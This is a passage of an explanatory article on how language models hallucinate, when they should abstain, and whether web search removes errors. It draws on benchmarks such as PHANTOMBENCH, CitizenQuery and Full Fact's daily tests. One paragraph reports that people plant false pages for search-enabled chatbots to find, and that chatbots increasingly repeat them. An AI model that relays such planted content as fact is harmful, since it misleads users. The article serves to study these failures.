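If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses L points, the two models tie when 68 − 22L = 59 − 5L, which gives an L of about 0.5. Gemini is therefore the better choice when a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has an even lower hallucination rate of 4%. But its net score, the new name for the index, is at most 46, the score that put Fable 5.1 in third place, so its accuracy is at most about 49%.

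Scores from the two versions aren't comparable, because version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy to separate the models. Suppose a model gets 4,000 of 6,000 questions right, which is 67%. If the test drops 1,000 of the questions it got right, its accuracy falls to 3,000 out of 5,000, or 60%, though the model hasn't changed. Most models score lower on the new version, but Fable 5.1's index rose from 43 to 46, so no simple conversion works for every model.

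Jackson and colleagues' instruction also sets no numerical threshold for "confident", so some of the difference between cautious and bold models may come from how they interpret that word rather than how well they judge their own answers.

### Estimating confidence

The simplest way to estimate a model's confidence is to use the probabilities it gives to its own output. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and multiplying their probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. But this is the probability of one wording, which can understate the model's confidence in the answer. If a model gives "7 March" a probability of 45% and "March 7" another 45%, it is 90% confident in the date. Post-training can also distort these probabilities, as it did in GPT-4.

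A program can instead ask the same question several times and group the answers by meaning. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues used in 2024 to detect hallucinations, measures how widely the answers spread:

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

where p_k is the share of answers in group k. It is zero if ten answers all agree and about 2.3 if all ten differ. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday would have given it away.

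Researchers can also train a probe, like the one Elbadry and colleagues used for changed facts, to predict whether an answer will be right. The probe may detect information that has little effect on the output, but training it requires access to the network and a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

### When a model is consistently wrong

These methods work only when an error leaves some trace in the model, as a guess usually does. Suppose a model gives its possible wrong answers to a question the probabilities w₁, w₂ and so on. Two independent attempts will agree on a wrong answer with probability

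$$w_1^2+w_2^2+\dots$$

If a model guesses a birthday at random from 365 dates, two of its answers will match about 0.3% of the time, so comparing them catches nearly every error. If a minister left office after the knowledge cutoff and the model still names them 95% of the time, two answers will match at least 90% of the time, and comparing them will usually miss the error. The model will also assign the outdated name a high probability. A probe trained to recognise ordinary recall probably won't flag the answer either, because the model is correctly recalling the name from its training data.

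Good calibration at the cutoff doesn't prevent this. Suppose a model is 95% confident in the name of each office-holder and is right 95% of the time when its training data end. With the four-year average tenure used earlier, about 31% of the names are out of date after 18 months, so only about 65% of its answers are still right. With a target of 90%, the model would answer every question. Its 95% confidence implies an average gain of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points per question, but it would actually lose about 2.5.

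A model can partly correct for this without learning any new names. If it has today's date, its own cutoff and a typical length of tenure, it can multiply its 95% by the 69% chance that the office hasn't changed hands. The result is 65%, which is below the target, so it should abstain. The correction works for facts that change at a fairly regular rate, but it helps little when something that hardly ever changes, such as a country's name, does change.

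### Questions about things that don't exist

If someone asks when an imaginary battle took place, the model should abstain or point out the mistake. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested this in 21 models, most of them small and open, using more than 60,000 invented names and terms. They recombined parts of real ones to make phrases like "Battle for Wagner" and "entermolecule chemistry", then discarded any that appeared in a text collection of 2.3 trillion tokens. They counted every response other than an abstention as a hallucination.

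The wording of the question made a large difference. The six models given the full test failed, on average, on 16.2% of questions that asked whether the thing exists and 33.4% of those that asked what it means. On a subset of invented terms, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 3% of the questions about existence and 35% of the questions about meaning. But for invented names of events, works and places, both rates were about 29%, so a question that assumes the thing exists isn't the only cause of failure.

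The scoring may exaggerate some failures. Levamisole is a real drug, so a model that explains the invented term "levamisole dermatitis" as skin inflammation caused by the drug has interpreted the words sensibly. The test counts this explanation as a hallucination unless the model presents it as a guess.

Larger models weren't reliably better. In the Qwen3 family, the failure rate on questions about where invented things were or took place fell from 33% at 1.7 billion parameters to 16% at 14 billion, then rose to 43% at 32 billion. The models that abstained most on invented concepts, such as Llama 3.1 8B, also tended to abstain more on common real ones, so they may have been more cautious about everything.

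Jung and Gonen also found that models treat invented concepts much like rare ones. Abstention rates on rare and invented concepts had a correlation of 0.755, compared with 0.322 for common and invented concepts. A model may therefore treat a question about the village doctor much like one about a doctor who never existed. Of 64 abstentions that the researchers checked by hand, 11 still included false claims about related things.

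### A signal that comes too late

A model may describe something that, if asked directly, it would say doesn't exist. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the cause of such behaviour inside ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used questions that have no definite answer and questions whose accompanying text lacked the necessary information. Before a model writes its first token, it gives every possible token a score, called a logit. The researchers calculated

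$$\Delta=\max(\text{logits of tokens that begin an answer})-\max(\text{logits of tokens that begin an abstention})$$

A token's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit. On one unanswerable question, a model had a Δ of 3.25, so its most likely first token for an answer was about 26 times (e^3.25) as probable as its most likely first token for an abstention.

Δ was generally lower for unanswerable questions and distinguished them from answerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.81 (0.5 is chance), so the networks contained information about which questions they could answer. But Δ still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

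Nguyen and colleagues traced the choice between answering and abstaining to a small set of components in each network, typically about 5% of the total. Those that favoured answering tended to be in earlier layers. The signal to abstain came mostly in the last fifth of the network and was often too weak to reverse the earlier tendency to answer.

Strengthening the abstaining components made the models answer fewer unanswerable questions (20%, down from 30%) but also decline more answerable ones (about 42%, up from 32%), so it mainly made them more cautious. A small classifier that used the components as separate inputs made the right decision 81.4% of the time, 12.2 points more often than the models' own Δ, mostly by cutting needless abstentions from 32% to 12.7%. If the test had about as many answerable as unanswerable questions, as the published rates suggest, the classifier still misclassified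 about a quarter of the unanswerable ones as answerable.

Semantic entropy hardly beat chance on these questions, with an average AUROC of 0.53. A model can give the same unsupported answer or the same refusal every time, and its responses then agree perfectly.

The study doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions. The question about the doctor's birthday has a right answer, but nothing in the question shows that the model doesn't know it, so a classifier trained on impossible questions might not help with such questions.

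### How often models abstain on everyday questions

People ask chatbots about benefits, taxes and other public services, where a wrong answer can cost them money. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Open Data Institute, introduced a set of over 22,000 such questions based on the British government's website. A language model wrote the questions in the style of online forums and drew the reference answers from the official pages. The researchers tested 11 models, most on 7,355 questions and the four ChatGPT models on samples of 500.

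The models abstained on between 0% and 1.4% of the questions. The program that detected abstentions also flagged about 0.7% of ordinary answers by mistake, so most of these rates are too low to distinguish from false alarms.

Most answers were good, with a median score between 0.86 and 0.96 out of 1. The score combines how many of a model's claims the reference answer supported with how much of that answer they covered. But some answers were badly wrong. The Open Data Institute reports that Llama 3.1 8B said a court order was required to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate, which is false. Qwen3-32B gave a small charity the standard tax deadline without asking about its legal form, which determines what return it must file and when. Asking would have been better than either answering or refusing.

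The low abstention rates don't by themselves show poor judgement, because a model has no need to abstain on questions it can answer. The same model can also behave very differently on another test. Claude 4.5 Haiku abstained on 0.4% of the public-service questions, but in 2025 it left about 62% of the AA-Omniscience questions unanswered or only partly answered. The AA-Omniscience questions were much harder, and the prompt told the model to abstain if it wasn't confident.

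### Who should set the threshold?

If a model declined half of all questions about benefits, people would have to search the government's website themselves, and some would give up. The penalty formula ignores this because it gives abstention a score of zero. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the user, a wrong one costs L and no answer costs a. Answering is then better when

$$p>\frac{L-a}{1+L}$$

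With L = 3 and a = 0, the threshold is 75%, as before. If having no answer is as bad as a right answer is good, a is 1 and the threshold drops to 50%. A user with a month to check a rule loses little when a model abstains, but one whose claim is due tonight may be better off with a probable answer and a warning.

A model can also give a less specific answer instead of guessing or not answering. For example, if it is confident of the season of a person's birthday but not the exact day, it can answer "in autumn".

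No single confidence threshold for answering suits every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. They also note that OpenAI's guidance for its models ranks right answers first, then no answer, then wrong answers, without specifying how much better each is than the next. Developers can't foresee the stakes of each conversation, while users often know the stakes but not how reliable the model is.

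Developers could reasonably publish how often a model's answers are right at each stated target, and the organisation that offers the service could choose a default target that users can change. A benefits office, for example, could set a high target for questions about eligibility and a lower one for finding the right form. For now, the office would have to set its targets higher than the accuracy it needs, because the four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested fell short of both the 75% and the 90% targets. A model with access to search can also look for the answer when its confidence is below the target.

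## Does search remove the error or move it?

A chatbot with web search can answer questions about events after its knowledge cutoff and about facts its weights don't store. It needs only one page that states the fact, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li showed their models each fact 100 to 1,000 times in training. Search also gives a model access to changes sooner. In the earlier example, a model was out of date on about 31% of offices 18 months after its cutoff. A search engine that picks up every change within a day could cut that to 0.07%.

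Real systems gain less than this, because searching takes several steps and any of them can go wrong.

### Five steps and one formula

Suppose a user asks who the health minister is. A chatbot that can search goes through five steps:

1. It decides whether to search. It may skip the search because the model is confident in an outdated name.
2. It writes a query. The query may leave out the country.
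3. It finds documents. The search engine may rank a three-year-old profile above last week's news.
4. It judges them. The model may trust the old profile even though a newer page contradicts it.
5. It answers from them. The model may read the right page and still name the deputy minister.

Let s be the chance that the system searches, and r the chance that the evidence it finds and relies on is right and current. Let e₀ be the error rate without a search, e₁ the rate with good evidence and e₂ the rate with bad evidence. The error rate of the whole system is then

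$$E=(1-s)\,e_0+s\,\bigl[\,r\,e_1+(1-r)\,e_2\,\bigr]$$

In an invented example, s = 0.9, r = 0.92, e₀ = 0.4, e₁ = 0.03 and e₂ = 0.6. The rate e₂ is below 1 because a model sometimes recognises a bad page and ignores it.

| What happens | Calculation | Errors per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.1 × 0.4 | 4.0 |
| Search finds good evidence | 0.9 × 0.92 × 0.03 | 2.5 |
| Search finds bad evidence | 0.9 × 0.08 × 0.6 | 4.3 |
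| Total | | 10.8 |

Search cuts the error rate from 40% to about 11%. Bad evidence causes the largest share of the remaining errors, although it affects only 7% of questions, and skipped searches cause almost as many.

Some of the remaining errors are new. If search is equally likely to fail whether or not the model could have answered unaided, it corrects about 33 of the 40 wrong answers and adds about 4 errors on questions the model would have got right. In this example, search mostly removes errors, but more than a third of the remaining ones come from searching.

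Searching helps only if r exceeds (e₂ − e₀)/(e₂ − e₁), which is 35% here. If the model got 95% of the questions right without searching, r would have to be above 96%. Searching for every question could therefore make a system less accurate on easy ones.

The total error also depends on which questions the system doesn't search for. If the unsearched tenth were all about capital cities, e₀ would be close to 0 and the total error about 7%. If they were all about facts that had changed since the cutoff, e₀ would be close to 1 and the total error about 17%.

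### Deciding whether to search

In January 2026, American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about the capture, and ChatGPT denied that it had happened. Wired blamed the model's knowledge cutoff of September 2024.

CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) disputes this explanation. When researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question two days after the raid, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers concluded that the system was inconsistent about when to search. The comparison isn't perfect, because a search would have returned many more articles by then.

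Companies don't run a search for every question because searching takes computing power and slows the answer. Routing software decides when to search, and companies don't disclose how it works. The search company Perplexity, whose product also gave Wired a wrong answer, said its system had flagged the question as likely fraud and so used a weaker process.

Models can be confident in outdated names, so an estimate of how often the answer changes would be a better trigger for a search than low confidence. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) tested whether models can make such estimates. Its dataset, RecencyQA, has 4,031 questions grouped into 12 classes by how soon their answers change, from within an hour to never.

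They also separated questions by whether the rate of change is steady. They call the question of who leads the Olympic medal table non-stationary because the answer can change within hours during the Games but not at all between them. A stationary question, such as who heads a company, stays in the same class at all times. Its answer may still change, but at a steady rate.

Six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters tried to assign each question to its class. Gemma 3 27B, with a few worked examples in the prompt, did best. It matched the label on 52% of questions and was within one class of it on 79%. The labels are uncertain, since another language model produced them and they matched the majority view of human annotators on 76% of a sample.

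A chatbot doesn't need to know exactly how often a fact changes. If its cutoff was 18 months ago, it should search for anything that typically changes within a year, so confusing "a day" with "a week" does no harm.

Piryani and colleagues then added a short scenario to each question, about 22 words on average, that indicated how fast the answer was changing. They conclude that this context helped on non-stationary questions but often harmed performance on stationary ones. Their accuracy figures support only the first claim. Across 18 runs, covering each of the six models with three kinds of prompt, context raised accuracy in 14 runs on non-stationary questions and in 13 on stationary ones. The median relative improvement was about 3% on stationary questions, compared with 14% on non-stationary ones. The scenarios also weren't search results, so the experiment doesn't show that retrieved documents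 harm answers about stable facts.

Stronger evidence comes from questions whose class depends on the scenario. Gemma classified each question in two scenarios with different correct classes. It got 47% right in one set of scenarios and 45% in the other, but it got both right for only 15% of questions. If the two results were independent, it would have got both right for 21%, so it tended to keep the same class when the situation changed. Routing software with this fault might treat an election result as slow-changing on election night.

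### The same chatbots with search on and off

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how much search helps with recent facts. Every day for two weeks in February 2026, they wrote multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC reports in six languages. They put 2,100 questions to six commercial models that could search the web, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro.

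With search turned off, the models got 51–61% right, compared with 89–97% with search. Search therefore reduced their error rate from 39–49% to 3–11%, a larger drop than in the invented example.

The scores without search are surprisingly high for news that was hours old. Each question had five options, so guessing would give 20%, and models could often rule some out. Some questions also asked about older facts mentioned in the news, such as when one Turkish district separated from another. *LiveNewsBench* (2026), which also uses fresh news, reports a lower score of 20.5% for Gemini 3 Pro without search. The same model got 74.3% without search on FreshQA, an older test of changing facts, so part of that test no longer requires new information.

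The multiple-choice format also inflates scores when systems can search. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the answer options in a one-day test, the best systems' scores fell by 11–13%, and the average drop was 16–17%. The researchers also expect worse results for sources less prominent than the BBC, which is easy to find on the web.

The evidence for rare facts is less direct. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a developer's paper on a new model, reports that a smaller model with search did substantially better than a larger one without it on short questions about facts that don't change. The developers also found that adding useful pages from searches to the training text improved factual scores, so the pages contained information that training had missed.

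Results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, give a rough idea of how much search helps. The model o4-mini got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong, while Google's AI search answers were 91% accurate in a New York Times test, according to the Ukrainian news site РБК-Україна's *ШІ-пошук Google потрапив у скандал через помилки і фейки*. The models differ, so search doesn't account for all of this gap, but a gap of more than 66 points is hard to explain without it.

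Questions that require several rare facts are harder. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes them in its search test because a model is less likely to have stored all the facts. To find the birthday of the doctor in a certain author's home village, a system must find the village, then the doctor, then the date. If each search has a 92% chance of finding good evidence, independently of the others, all three succeed only 78% of the time.

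### How search goes wrong

Finding the wrong source, or no relevant source, caused over 70% of the errors in Suzgun and colleagues' study. Once a model had a correct source, it almost always extracted the right answer. In the formula, e₁ was small and most of the remaining error came from a low r.

Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79%, compared with 89–91% in the other languages. The models wrote fluent Hindi but cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English pages gave different details from the local reports. Publishers also restrict some pages. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* notes that the BBC restricts automated copying of its site and has threatened legal action against AI companies. A company that follows these restrictions will cite the BBC less often, however good its search is.

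A mistake in the user's question can carry over into the search. When the researchers changed a detail of a real event so that the question contained a false premise, the models' accuracy dropped from 88–96% to 19–70%. The most vulnerable model accepted invented facts 64% of the time. Accuracy on these questions depended not only on spotting the false premise but also on finding the right source. The model that spotted the most false premises (80%) was less accurate than one that spotted 59% but was better at finding the right source, and it came second overall.

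Search can also turn refusals into false statements by leading chatbots to false pages, which people sometimes plant for them to find. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tests chatbots on false claims in the news. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reposts NewsGuard's finding that chatbots declined to answer 31% of such questions in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had begun to search the live web. The share of answers that repeated false claims rose over the same period. NewsGuard partly blames the chatbots' growing tendency to answer every question, sometimes using pages written by propagandists.

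Checking whether an answer matches its sources doesn't catch this kind of error. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) therefore scores the credibility of the sources as well, because an accurate summary of an unreliable page is still unreliable. (How models weigh documents that contradict each other is a separate problem.)

Better evidence can greatly improve results. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment in which researchers gave models relevant summaries of articles by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The best system reached an F1 score of 0.90, up from 0.27 without them. F1 combines how many of a model's verdicts are right with how many of the true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect. The summaries probably contained many of the verdicts, so this is close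 to the best case, in which r is almost 1. For most questions, nobody has prepared such summaries.

### Full Fact's daily questions

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The questions covered simple facts and civic matters such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October, reports that the chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive topics. But they sometimes presented outdated information as current, or rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

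The Turkish news site TRT Haber names the five chatbots as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and describes several of the errors. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Several chatbots gave the weekly payment for asylum seekers as £8.86, although it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. When asked what year England last won a major football trophy, several answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The right answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship.

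Whether these were failures of search depends on which chatbots could search. Gemini almost certainly had live data. When asked on 4 August how many migrants had arrived in small boats in the first half of the year, it answered 12,210. Full Fact worked out that Gemini had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from a total of 14,526 up to 1 August, so its figure wrongly included arrivals on 1 August. No model could have learned those numbers in training and been released by 4 August. Gemini had found good evidence but made a mistake in using it.

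The other four chatbots' errors don't show whether they had web access. DeepSeek could have named Starmer from its weights alone, or after a search that returned an old page. A chatbot that searches on some days and not others would alternate between answering 2025 and 2022, but so might one without search, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. The benchmark therefore measures how reliable the answers were, not how much search helped.

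In August, Full Fact (2026) reported 39 major errors from five months of asking models about fast-moving stories, including fake images and false claims that were spreading online. Some models kept making the same errors after Full Fact had published its fact checks. Full Fact tested the models through the companies' APIs, and OpenAI and Google objected that this isn't the product the public uses.

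Little reliable text exists in the first hours of a story, so r can be much lower than usual. If r fell to 0.5 in the invented example, the total error would be 32%, so search would have removed only a fifth of the original 40%. A fact check raises the chance of finding good evidence only if the system searches again and the search engine ranks the fact check above the false claim.

### What search cannot supply

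Search can only find what somebody has written down. If no document gives the village doctor's birthday, search doesn't help, and the model should abstain. It can also suggest where to ask, such as the doctor's surgery.

Search also can't find an event until somebody reports it. If a minister resigns at noon and the first report appears at one o'clock, every search in between will support the old answer. Web search reduces the wait for new information from months to hours or minutes, but the first report of some events, such as a secret agreement, may come years later.

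A new kind of task may need a method rather than a fact. If a user asks for the best move in a game invented last week, a search might find the rules or advice on similar games, but nobody has published the answer for that position, so the model has to work it out.

Nor can search settle the disputed death toll if the agency's and the hospital's reports are the only ones anyone has published.

### Is the remaining error small enough to ignore?

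Some people argue that chatbots with search are now good enough for most everyday questions. They can point to scores above 90% on same-day news and to the mostly accurate answers in Full Fact's test. A chatbot's value to a user also depends on how it compares with the alternative, usually an ordinary search.

Chatbots have matched or beaten ordinary search in two tests. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) randomly assigned people in Britain to research political topics with a chatbot or by searching the internet, and the two groups' knowledge improved about equally. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 30 questions that NPR and NewsGuard based on false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Chatbots correctly debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and did better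 than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. These questions were designed to mislead, so everyday ones should be easier.

Other tests are less favourable. The consumer group Which? scored ChatGPT 64% overall on consumer questions and Perplexity, the best tool, 71%. Those scores include clarity and usefulness, so they aren't accuracy rates. In a test of 15 common money questions, Which? found the tools generally good at finding and summarising information, especially for simpler questions.

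News seems to be harder. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study of four assistants by 22 public broadcasters, found major accuracy problems in 20% of answers, according to Popular Information. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that the start-up Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections in 2026. This figure can't be compared with error rates on short questions, because Forum AI graded the answers with its own model and an answer with twenty claims has twenty chances to contain an error.

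A small error rate can still produce many errors. At 91% accuracy, someone who asks ten questions has a 61% chance of getting at least one wrong answer, if the errors are independent. РБК-Україна reports an estimate that Google's AI answers would contain tens of millions of errors a day if the 9% error rate held for all searches. Google replies that SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't reflect what people search for. The objection is fair because many everyday searches are about common facts that models rarely get wrong.

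The opposing view is probably right about most questions with stable, well-documented answers, and about many recent facts that major outlets have reported. It is weaker for benefits, taxes and other rules that change or vary by region, because the errors are concentrated there and can be costly. A user could check only those answers, but would have to know which they are. TRT Haber reports that Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said the answers came in the same confident tone whether or not they were current. A date and a link beside each figure that can change would let the user see, for example, that the £8.86 figure came from a page older than June 2025.
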